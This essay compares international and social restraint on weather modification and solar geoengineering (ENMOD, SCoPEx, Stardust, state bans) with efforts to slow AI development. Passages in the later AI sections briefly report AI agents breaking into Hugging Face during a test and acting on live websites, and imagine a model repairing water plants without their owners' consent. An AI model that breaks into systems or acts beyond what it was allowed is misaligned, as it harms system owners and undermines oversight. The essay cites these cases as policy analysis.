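Jozef Goldblat, a Polish diplomat and arms control scholar, criticised the treaty almost immediately. According to Jarose, he thought the listed disasters were useless as weapons because no army could confine an earthquake or a tidal wave to its enemy. He also objected that the requirement about effects excluded smaller techniques, and he wanted an absolute ban. In 2019 the legal scholar Emily Crawford called ENMOD a "toothless tiger" and a treaty of no practical value.

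Jarose thinks both critics misread the treaty. They treat its list of disasters as a definition of what it covers, but the negotiators chose those examples because causing any of them would always violate the treaty. Lesser acts can also violate it if their effects are large enough. The definition doesn't require advanced technology, and delegates repeatedly discussed burning forests and diverting rivers. Her best evidence is the 1992 decision on herbicides, since spraying plants from an aircraft was already old technology in 1976.

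She also traces the sceptics' citations. Richard Falk, writing in 1989, based his view that the treaty banned only methods outside rational warfare on Goldblat alone. Another author cited Falk in 1993, and a third cited that author in 2004. The apparent consensus therefore rested largely on Goldblat's commentary, though he could still have been right.

On Jarose's reading, Russia would probably have broken ENMOD if it deliberately destroyed Ukraine's Kakhovka Dam in 2023, because it would have manipulated a river's flow for a military purpose and severely damaged another member. Her argument about China's artificial islands in the South China Sea is weaker. She suggests that building military bases on reefs may also break the treaty because it damaged fish stocks on which Vietnam depends. But the treaty forbids using environmental change as the means of injuring another state, and China built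 the islands to hold bases. The harm to fish stocks looks more like collateral damage, which she agrees the treaty doesn't cover.

The 1992 conference did not fully endorse Jarose's view. Only 32 of the 55 members attended, and Canada's delegate complained that some governments considered ENMOD a treaty about future technology while accepting that it covered herbicides. Jarose is right that this position makes little sense. Her reading of the text is more convincing than her critics', but it doesn't answer the objection about enforcement. A complaint about Kakhovka would go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. She argues that a treaty obligation still makes it easier for other governments to protest, and that a state may hesitate if it expects to be accused of a violation. This benefit is real but modest, and it depends on governments being willing to make the accusation.

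### What an ENMOD for AI would miss

If governments copied the treaty for AI, they would promise not to injure each other through hostile use of AI that has widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. "Widespread" would need a new definition, since software can affect computers in every country without covering any particular area. The definition of "severe" could stay as it is.

The AI treaty would cover a government that used a model to shut down another country's power grid. International law already forbids much of this. Jarose similarly argues that artificial earthquakes would count as a use of force under the UN Charter with or without ENMOD. The AI treaty could still help by settling that cyberattacks above a certain size are forbidden, and by creating a committee of experts to establish who carried them out.

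But a similar ban on hostile uses of AI would miss most unilateral deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and nobody at the company or in the US government wanted to injure anyone. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would fall outside the ban for the same reason. If a company released a model that let its customers undercut a foreign industry and ruined a town, the company's purpose would be commercial. A developer that published a model's weights would also have a peaceful purpose, even if a stranger later used them to attack a hospital.

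A ban on hostile use also misses harm done with good intentions. A company might have a model that can find flaws in the software that runs water plants. Fearing that criminals will soon have the same ability, it might send the model to repair plants around the world without asking their owners. If one repair went wrong, a city could lose its water for two weeks. The company would have meant to help, as might a government that cooled the planet and dried out a neighbour. The unilateralist's curse concerns well-meaning actors like these, and an ENMOD for AI would not restrain them.

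The purpose of cloud seeding is also easier to judge than the purpose of an AI model. When an air force seeds clouds over an enemy's supply route, its aim is fairly obvious once the flights become known. A single AI model may write insurance letters and also search for software flaws, either to fix them or to exploit them. A government could keep an attack tool for years and truthfully describe it as a tool for testing its own defences.

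The biggest difference between weather modification and AI is how much restrictions would require people to give up. In 1974 the Pentagon had two fog-clearing programmes and little hope for other kinds of weather modification. Officials who thought they were banning useless weapons still insisted on keeping the right to modify rain and fog. Companies now earn billions from AI, more than a billion people use it, and armies want it as well. Governments would probably demand much larger exceptions for AI because it works.

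### Banning development instead

Two early proposals for a weather treaty would have banned work on the techniques as well as their use. American officials refused for practical reasons. Robert Ingersoll of the State Department said at the August 1974 meeting that nobody could tell peaceful research on weather modification from military research. Kissinger noted with apparent satisfaction that research and development could continue under either remaining option.

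The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the danger of banning development without checking compliance. It forbids states to develop or stockpile biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its programme. States that complied were then worse off than if everyone had known that the programmes were continuing.

Large AI models are easier to monitor during development than during use, while the reverse is true of weather modification. Governments can find the huge data centres where developers train leading models, but hostile use may require only a few computers, which could be anywhere. This gives governments a practical reason to regulate AI at an earlier stage than they regulated weather modification.

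In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, which would do this by national law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Casar has since called for prioritizing a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

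The bill would apply whatever the developer's purpose, so it would cover the commercial and well-meaning projects that an ENMOD for AI would miss. American courts could enforce it without asking the Security Council. But it would bind only developers within reach of American law. If a Chinese laboratory is six months behind, an American pause longer than that would let it build the system first unless China also stopped. A precursor list broad enough to stop a dangerous system early may also cover products that people already use, as the title of Reason's article alleges, while a narrow list may take effect too late.

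The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, published a draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China whose members would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and track AI chips so that inspectors could check compliance. The limit is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. People could keep using existing models, but companies would have to give up the next generation. That would be a far greater sacrifice than any government made for ENMOD.

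Counting chips would not be enough, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer calculations. If the number of calculations needed fell by half each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ today would fit under the limit of 10²⁴ in a little over three years. The draft therefore restricts some research as well. Ingersoll's difficulty then returns, because a researcher with a good idea and a few chips looks much the same whether the idea will make a medical model cheaper or a dangerous one possible. Inspectors would probably have much more success against large projects than against small ones, so the draft would delay superintelligence without ruling it out.

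### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent much longer negotiating over military AI than the superpowers spent on ENMOD. On 21 November 2026 a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the agreement followed 13 years of discussion. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

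ENMOD took 29 months to get from the Moscow summit to the General Assembly's approval. Talks on autonomous weapons have moved more slowly, partly because the Geneva conference works by consensus, so one determined government can hold up a text, whereas the General Assembly approved ENMOD over eight objections. But the main reason is probably that armies value autonomous weapons. The two strongest military powers wrote ENMOD themselves in the 1970s, and they are now among those resisting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

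The war in Ukraine has made restraint riskier. Dasdan (2026) points out in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones while diplomats were discussing limits on weapons. Most of these drones still have human pilots, but an army that loses pilots or radio links has a strong reason to let software take over. A government may sincerely support rules in Geneva and still buy the weapons, because its soldiers could face an enemy who has them.

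Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most powerful AI, because models that write software for a bank or speed up a company's own research don't select targets. The talks are therefore better as a test of whether rivals can agree to limit a useful form of AI than as a way to stop a company from deploying powerful AI.

### How far arms control is a guide

Writers on AI usually compare it with nuclear weapons and seldom with weather modification. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology built by private companies, that it is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that even when two technologies differ, comparing them can supply concepts, make ambitious proposals thinkable, or show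 why a policy that worked for one would fail for the other.

A failed comparison can teach something, and ENMOD is an example. It also shows how a successful comparison can mislead. ENMOD's signatures and lack of known breaches make it look like a success, but that record is much less impressive because the Pentagon had tried weather modification as a weapon, could not show that it worked, and kept the right to continue research. A survey of only the treaties that governments signed will include a disproportionate number of cases where they gave up little by signing.

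Nuclear history includes harder cases. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities and the raw materials for them. The Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who attribute the rejection to a Soviet belief that the plan would lock in American dominance. They argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

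If the United States and China both stopped training larger models today, the United States would keep its lead of some months, so Chinese officials might see such a ban much as the Soviets saw the Baruch Plan. But because the lead is small, a freeze would be less unfair than the American nuclear monopoly of 1946. A deal would be easier if both governments feared the next generation of AI more than they feared being slightly behind. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers yet agree on what stability in AI would mean.

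Dasdan rates AI as less favourable for cooperation than successful arms control cases on most of eight measures. He also gives the governance of transformative AI a worse score than climate change or nuclear weapons on his own index. The scores reflect his judgement of how severe each problem is, so they add little to his arguments. But he is right that a rival could gain a great deal by breaking an AI agreement, and that others may not find out in time.

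The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the best evidence that states can limit a technology with large commercial uses. It bans the development of chemical weapons, and inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants to check. Companies could accept this because a plant that makes fertiliser or plastic has no need to make nerve gas, so complying takes some paperwork and a few visits. The draft treaty on superintelligence would require much more of AI developers, because the ability to find a flaw in a bank's software helps both an attacker and the bank trying to repair it, and customers pay for a model that has this ability.

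## Restraint by scientists, funders and the public

No treaty forbids a government to cool the planet for peaceful reasons, yet no government has tried, partly because people who cannot make international law have obstructed it. Scientists can treat a subject as disreputable, funders can refuse to pay for it, a city can refuse a site, and protesters can make a project too awkward for a university to continue. AI Impacts describes the opposition to solar geoengineering as acting first on published papers, then on outdoor experiments, then on deployment. Opposition at one stage delays the next, because a government without experimental results doesn't know what it would be deploying.

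This kind of restraint takes few resources and needs no agreement between rivals, but it depends on the actor having a reputation, a grant or a lease to lose. General Electric gave up weather control after the Savannah hurricane, while the small rainmaking firms carried on.

### When Washington stopped paying

The federal government sharply cut spending on weather modification between 1972 and 1975, soon after the Rapid City flood and the exposure of Operation Popeye, both in the summer of 1972. But the research had also produced few results that a congressman could cite in its favor, so it is hard to say how much of the cut was due to public anger.

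The federal cuts mainly stopped research. Farmers, water districts and power companies paid for their own seeding, so they had no reason to stop. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, counted at least 66 seeding programmes in ten states, while federal research money had fallen below $500,000 a year. Water districts buy seeding to get more snow, so they will rarely pay to leave half their storms unseeded for comparison. The country therefore kept seeding for decades without finding out how well it worked. The SNOWIE experiment, which measured the snow produced by individual seeding flights, took place in 2017 with National Science Foundation funding.

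### Crutzen's essay of 2006

Before 2006, climate scientists published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering, according to AI Impacts. Many feared that talk of a cheap way to cool the planet would weaken the case for cutting emissions. Edward Teller's 1997 proposal of a sunscreen for the planet had not changed their minds.

Paul Crutzen was harder to ignore because he had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer. In August 2006 he published an essay on the subject in the journal *Climatic Change*. He began by noting that sulphur from power stations kills hundreds of thousands of people a year and also reflects sunlight, so cleaning it up would save lives but speed up warming. Sulphur particles last about a week in the lower atmosphere and a year or two in the stratosphere, so a much smaller amount placed in the stratosphere could replace the lost cooling. Crutzen wrote that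 he would rather see greenhouse gas emissions fall, but that attempts to cut them had been "grossly unsuccessful", and he called for research into the method.

By 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, infers that scientific communities are small enough for one prestigious member to change what the rest will discuss. That makes a publication taboo vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, because it lasts only until one sufficiently respected scientist decides that it does more harm than good. Crutzen may well have been right, but the taboo would have ended just as quickly if he had been wrong.

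### Two experiments that stopped

Most of the new papers reported computer models. In 2014 researchers at Harvard proposed to test part of the models outdoors with SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment. A balloon would release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, which is less than an ordinary airliner emits on a typical flight. Instruments would measure how the particles behaved and how they affected the chemistry of the air. Talati (2025), who sat on the independent advisory committee that Harvard set up in 2019, gives an account of the project in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*.

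In 2021 the team planned to fly the balloon in northern Sweden to test the equipment, without releasing anything. Leaders of the Sami, the region's Indigenous people, objected strongly, the committee advised against the flight, and the researchers called it off. They considered an American site, then cancelled the whole experiment in March 2024.

The opponents in Sweden objected to what the flight was a step towards. They cannot have been worried about pollution from the flight itself, because it involved no release of material. Better safety data would not have answered their objection, and the project had no other institution to appeal to, because nobody has the authority to decide whether the world should take such a step.

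The second experiment took place at Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. Researchers from the University of Washington, supported by the non-profit SilverLining, sprayed sea salt from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, an aircraft carrier that is now a museum. They were studying marine cloud brightening, which means spraying salt into low clouds over the sea so that the clouds reflect more sunlight. They made sure the work was legal but did not consult the public until it had begun and was in the news. The city council also learned the full scope of the experiment only then. It paused the experiment and later stopped it, although independent studies found no danger to health or the environment.

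Talati advises researchers to involve local people early and openly. The two cases give that advice only limited support. Harvard did much more consulting than Alameda's researchers, but its experiment also ended, ten years after it was proposed and without a flight. The Alameda team sprayed some salt before its experiment ended. Talati reports that some scientists now wonder whether they should be less open.

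Refusals by individual places should be a weak barrier. If a team has ten possible sites and each has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is only 11%, so a determined team will probably find a site. SCoPEx ended because Harvard cared about its reputation, whereas a company with no public reputation could have kept looking.

### The 2010 decision on biodiversity

Governments have made one worldwide statement on geoengineering. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that almost every country except the United States has joined, adopted a paragraph that campaigners call a moratorium. The text, which appears on the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* page, "invites" governments to consider guidance that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until it has an adequate scientific basis and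 its risks have been properly considered. It exempts small studies in a "controlled setting" if they are needed to gather specific data and their effects have been assessed beforehand. It does not settle whether a balloon experiment in the open stratosphere takes place in a controlled setting.

The convention's decision is an invitation to governments and does not bind them. In 2013 and again in 2015, the convention's staff asked members what they had done about it. Five governments answered: Estonia, Britain, France, Canada and Bolivia. ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024) reports that members reaffirmed the decision by consensus in 2024 and urged governments to carry it out. ETC Group, which campaigns against geoengineering, sees this as a clear message. Just Security's *As Solar Geoengineering Enters its Startup Phase* finds that the decision has had little practical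 effect.

In July 2012, less than two years after the decision, the American businessman Russ George breached it by spreading 100 tons of iron sulphate on the Pacific near British Columbia. He hoped that algae would bloom and absorb carbon dioxide. Skibba's *How One Company Wants to Make Geoengineering Profitable* calls it the largest known geoengineering experiment at the time. Canada was a member of the convention, whose members had adopted a separate decision against ocean fertilisation in 2008.

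### The campaign for a non-use agreement

In January 2022 a group of academics began campaigning for firmer limits through a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. The proposal asks governments to refuse public funding for the technology, ban outdoor experiments, grant no patents, never deploy it, and oppose it as a policy option in international bodies. The campaign argues that current international institutions could not govern planetary cooling fairly, so research would only bring an ungovernable technology closer. Hundreds of researchers have signed in support.

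In November 2026, a group of lawyers and scientists led by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh argued that precaution in international law restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable (University of Amsterdam, *Precaution means non-use*, 2026). They argue that nobody can get this evidence safely for solar geoengineering, because only full-scale deployment would show its effects on the climate and ecosystems. They were replying partly to a working paper that the UN Environment Programme published in May, which found solar geoengineering not viable at present but described continued research under international oversight as prudent.

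About sixty other scientists signed an open letter asking for more research. *Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) reports that a leading scientist argued for treating the technology as a serious option. Much of the disagreement is about what a small experiment can reveal. Wewerinke-Singh's group is right that releasing a few kilograms of chalk cannot show what would happen to the monsoon. But it might show that the particles clump together and fall out, or that they damage ozone, and either result would be a reason never to deploy them. Banning outdoor tests removes the cheapest way to find such reasons. The campaigners could correctly answer that each successful test would also make deployment look more respectable, a concern that no experiment can settle.

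The commitments would also affect different organizations. A ban on public funding would end the work of ARIA, a British agency that answers to elected officials and has an independent oversight committee, but it would not affect a company funded by venture capital. A promise by governments never to deploy would be more effective against such a company, because governments are its only likely customers. But the governments most tempted to buy its services are also the least likely to make that promise.

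Some governments already oppose solar geoengineering. Just Security reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, is against it. In 2024 Switzerland proposed an international panel of experts to study the technology, but withdrew the proposal after African governments and others objected. This was also a form of restraint, although the panel would only have produced a report.

### Make Sunsets and Stardust

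Make Sunsets, a two-person American start-up, launches weather balloons that carry sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. The quantities are far too small to affect the climate. After the company's early launches in Mexico, the government there said in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced in a press release, *EPA Demands Answers from Unregulated Geoengineering Start-Up* (2025), that it had demanded information from the company. The agency also said that Mexico had banned Make Sunsets, a claim it later had to correct, according to Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*.

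Researchers' disapproval did not stop Make Sunsets' launches, because the company never needed a grant or a journal publication. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* records the complaint that the company discredits more "responsible" work. A shortage of money may stop the launches. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reports that the company has 13 months of cash left.

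Stardust is a more serious company. Three Israeli physicists founded it in 2023, and it has raised $75 million (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). It is developing its own particle, along with equipment to disperse and monitor it, and wants to sell the whole system to governments. It has also hired a Washington lobbying firm.

Stardust's particle consists of silica and calcium carbonate, according to SRM360's *Stardust*, so a private company is now developing a product from material that Harvard could not release even in kilogram amounts. The same page cites a 2023 investor presentation which stated that Stardust had already tested particles outdoors at low altitude. The public did not learn of this until 2025. The company says that it was checking measuring equipment, using materials such as the white smoke from air shows, and that this was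 not a geoengineering experiment. Harvard's Swedish flight would also have been an equipment check, with no release of any material. Harvard cancelled the flight after announcing it and facing protests, whereas Stardust completed its tests without announcing them publicly.

In April 2026 Stardust published 14 pages of safety rules for the whole field. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) describes them as an effort to calm worries about commercial motives. In SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*, Talati objects that the company wrote the rules itself and that nobody independent can verify them. Marianna Linz, an atmospheric physicist at the research organisation Reflective, finds many of them reasonable but says that Stardust is violating its own commitment to transparency. Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, replies that the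 company will publish its science, disclose the particle's composition and let outsiders test its claims.

Yedvab has also pledged not to deploy without governments' approval. The pledge is believable because Stardust has nobody else to sell to. But approval from one government would satisfy it, and one willing government is enough for unilateral deployment. A company with a finished product and investors to repay will also look hard for that government. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir et al., 2026) argues that engineered particles can help build the measuring tools that any decision would need. Amyad Spector, one of its four writers, is a founder of Stardust. The paper may be right about the tools, but Stardust would benefit if governments accepted its argument.

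### Reykjavik, October 2026

In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for the Global Risk and Stabilization Summit, a meeting on deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) calls it a hesitant coming out for a field that most scientists and policymakers had not dared to discuss. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American non-profit, organised the summit. Its chief scientist, Joshua Elliott, told Heatmap that the world had passed every reasonable threshold at which existing climate policy could work, and that Donald Trump's second election had been "such a nail in the coffin".

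Attitudes had therefore shifted partly because the alternative looked worse. The original taboo was based on the hope that governments would cut emissions if nobody offered them an easier way. Scientists who give up that hope no longer have their main reason to stay silent.

Talati's organisation, the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), took part and had mixed views afterwards. DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions* reports that well-funded, technically skilled newcomers are entering quickly, and that some are pressing for fewer constraints on research. Few people from poorer and more vulnerable countries took part, although the Global Risk and Stabilization Summit had offered to pay for some of their travel. Most of the earlier restraint came from scientists and donors in rich countries, who also make up most of those now reconsidering it.

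### State bans and chemtrails

By late 2025, according to Just Security, legislators in 34 US states had proposed bans on solar geoengineering, and Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida had passed them. Some supporters were reasonably concerned that a start-up could release chemicals over people who had never agreed to it. Others believed the "chemtrails" theory that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals for controlling the weather or the population. The trails are mostly ice, which forms when water vapour from the engines freezes.

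The laws also cover ordinary cloud seeding. Tennessee's law forbids releasing substances into the air to affect the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. Florida made breaking its ban a felony, with fines of up to $100,000. It also repealed its permit system for seeding and told airports to report aircraft equipped for it. Farmers in either state can no longer hire a cloud seeder, however well tested the method.

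The three states gave up little by passing the bans, because none of them had a seeding programme. Western states such as Utah and Idaho, which depend on mountain snow, still pay for seeding. A state also can't protect itself from solar geoengineering by banning it, since particles released in the stratosphere over the ocean would spread above Florida anyway. The bans won't reassure believers in chemtrails either, because aircraft will keep leaving trails over Tennessee, and people who take these for a chemical programme will now think that someone is breaking the law.

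### Was it really a temptation?

AI Impacts studied solar geoengineering in 2023 because it wanted cases in which people gave up a valuable technology, as a guide to whether they might do so with AI. It estimates that the global benefit would be about a thousand times the direct cost, but no single actor would receive all of it. The study also considers what particular actors would gain, which makes their restraint look like less of a sacrifice.

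| Possible deployer | What it stands to gain | Why it has not acted, according to AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| A large country | About $10 billion a year, net | Too little research to know that the risks are small |
| A coastal city | Less flooding | Levees and dikes cost the same or less |
| An oil company | Protection for its market | A backlash could cost it important customers |
| A broad group of countries | Most of the global benefit | Agreement is very hard to reach |

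A large country gains between a thousandth and a hundredth of the estimated global benefit. If deployment costs tens of billions of dollars a year, as Horton and colleagues estimate for a fast programme, that gain could disappear. Korzekwa, who also works at AI Impacts, concedes that uncertainty about who could capture the value is the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation.

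The study rejects two common explanations for the restraint. One is the fear that geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions, but governments were not cutting emissions very rationally anyway. The other is the lack of international rules, which rarely stops large countries from pursuing their interests. The study instead attributes the restraint to the lack of outdoor experiments, which it explains by opposition from climate scientists and from small environmental groups that fought each proposal. It does not consider that nobody has built the aircraft, which might be enough to explain the restraint. The lack of aircraft and the lack of experiments are related, though, since no government would order a fleet for an untested method.

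Some of the account is now out of date. AI Impacts wrote in March 2023 that nobody was doing outdoor experiments with stratospheric particles and that funding agencies rarely paid for geoengineering research. Make Sunsets had already launched balloons by then, though this barely counted as research. ARIA has since funded 22 projects, five of which include small outdoor experiments. In one, described in SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, a balloon will carry a box of mineral dust 15 to 22 kilometres up, expose the dust to the air there for up to a few weeks, and bring it back. Depending on the exchange rate, Stardust has raised close to or more than the £56.8 million that ARIA's whole programme cost at its launch in 2025. The finding that no state has deployed geoengineering still holds.

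These changes let us test the explanation. If scientists' opposition was the main barrier, governments should become more interested as results come in over the next few years. If they don't, the gain was probably too small to tempt them.

### Calls to slow down AI

AI researchers have used the same methods to try to restrain a technology that people badly want. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, called on all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including some of the field's best-known researchers, but no leading laboratory paused. In October 2025 another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, but development continued.

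Opponents of geoengineering had a much easier task than critics of AI. They made up most of a small field, and the work they opposed needed grants that they helped award. AI's critics are a minority in a large field, and their employers pay for the research. Korzekwa doubted in 2023 that a taboo could work on AI because so many people had already built careers in it. He also compared funding. Annual funding for AI was then about $100 billion, more than a thousand times what Stardust has raised in total. Investors in solar geoengineering must also wait for a government to become a customer, whereas an AI company can sell a model as soon as it finishes testing it.

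A single company can still withhold a model, but others may quickly make its restraint pointless by building their own. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. By August two recent graduates had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing, and OpenAI released the full model in November. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. Leading models today cost far more to copy, but the best open-weight models are still only some months behind, so a company that withholds a leading model gains about as little time as OpenAI did.

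People who work on solar geoengineering now cite AI as a warning. Talati describes AI as a field where hype and profit outpaced any shared rules. *When Governance Lags* (Peterson and Nicholson, 2026) uses AI as its example of how hard restraint becomes when security is at stake.

### The antitrust suit

Company leaders have also supported slowing AI development, which created a legal problem that climate scientists never had. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public statements supporting a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. OpenAI's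 Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Each company may decide on its own to slow down, even if the others do the same, so the subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that they said similar things in public. A similar claim against Harvard's researchers and the critics of SCoPEx would be harder to win, because they weren't competitors restricting a product.

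Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on its members competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that competitors cannot justify such a rule by arguing that competition is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

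The law therefore discourages the simplest remedy for the unilateralist's curse, having the few actors talk and then act together. A company that slows down alone is safe from antitrust law but loses customers to the others. If they all agree to slow down, none falls behind, but they may have to pay damages. Even a weak suit discourages talking, because the companies' lawyers will advise them to say less.

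Companies can still share test results or agree on how to report accidents with much less antitrust risk, since neither limits what they sell. They would need the government's help to agree on a slowdown. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used the act during the Covid pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for safety talks, though probably not for an agreement to delay a product.

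### What would count as an outdoor test of AI?

Blocking SCoPEx worked because an outdoor test needed a physical site, the public could learn of it in advance, and governments were unlikely to deploy solar geoengineering without the results. No single step in AI development has all three features.

Building a data centre comes closest on the first two. Residents can object to it, and councils can refuse permission. The research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. The residents were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and noise, as Alameda's council was worried about its own town. But, as with the ten sites, a company needs permission in only a few places, and it can train the next model in the data centres it already has. As Korzekwa points out, it is also hard to tell from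 outside whether a data centre is training a new AI or updating a search engine.

A test that lets an AI agent reach the live internet is the closest match in kind to a balloon experiment that releases particles, because both can affect people who never agreed to take part. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and so was at least one of the Claude models that acted on real websites in 2026. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which shows that a company can stop these tests without a protest or a law.

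Stopping internet-connected tests would not delay deployment, however. A government has to know what particles do before it orders a fleet of aircraft, but an AI company can release a model after testing it only in a closed environment and fix problems as customers report them. If companies gave up these tests but kept releasing agents, customers would be the first to find out how the agents behave on real websites. Restraint on AI would therefore have to apply to releases as well as tests, and by the time of release a company has already paid to develop the model and has buyers waiting.

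## How other states can respond to an actor that goes ahead

If a government starts cooling the planet, other governments can protest, impose sanctions, cancel the cooling by technical means, sabotage the programme or go to war. They would have similar options if a rival seemed about to gain overwhelming power from AI.

### Protest and sanctions

Protest is the easiest response, and it occasionally works. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The court told France to avoid dropping fallout on them while it considered the case, but France tested again that summer. New Zealand sent a frigate to the test zone, and Australian trade unions boycotted French goods. The next year France announced that it would move its tests underground. Giving way was much easier because France could keep its bomb without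 spreading fallout. A country that wants to cool itself with stratospheric particles has no similar alternative, because the particles spread around the globe.

Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, expect governments to begin with diplomacy and legal complaints, go to the UN Security Council, and then impose increasingly harsh sanctions if there is time. The Council could order every country to impose sanctions, but a country able to cool the planet would probably have an ally with a veto. Threatened states could still impose sanctions themselves, which might stop India but probably not China or the United States.

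### Cancelling the cooling

Weitzman's free driver can impose its preferred amount of cooling because nobody can remove the particles. Counter-geoengineering would let other states counteract that cooling. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* describes two kinds. A country could warm the planet to offset the cooling, for instance by releasing a powerful but short-lived greenhouse gas, or neutralise the particles, for instance with a chemical that made them fall out of the atmosphere sooner. Nobody has built a working system of either kind.

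*Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) uses game theory to examine what would happen if countries could counteract one another's geoengineering. The possible outcomes are a "climate clash" in which countries escalate opposing interventions, a treaty under which all countries abstain from both geoengineering and counter-geoengineering, or joint deployment. The outcome depends heavily on how far apart the countries' preferred temperatures are.

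A made-up example shows why. Country A wants 2 °C of cooling and country B wants none. Each country's loss is the square of the gap between the cooling it gets and the cooling it wants, plus a tenth of the square of the temperature change it produces, all in degrees. If B can't respond, A produces about 1.8 °C of cooling. If B can, it cancels most of that, A sprays more, B cancels more, and so on, because each step reduces the loss of the country that takes it. They stop when A is producing about 10.5 °C of cooling and B about 9.5 °C of warming, which leaves the planet about 1 °C cooler. The table gives the losses, along with those for a milder disagreement in which B wants 1.5 °C of cooling.

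| Outcome | A's loss (B wants none) | B's loss (B wants none) | A's loss (B wants 1.5 °C) | B's loss (B wants 1.5 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A acts and B can't respond | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Clash | 12.1 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Neither acts | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| They share the work and split the difference | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

When B wants no cooling, A loses three times as much in a clash as it would by doing nothing, so it has good reason to hold back. When B wants 1.5 °C, both countries lose most if neither acts, so they will probably deploy together and argue only about the amount. Cheaper technology makes a clash worse because both sides can escalate further. If the cost of effort were halved, A's loss from a clash when B wants no cooling would rise from 12 to 22.

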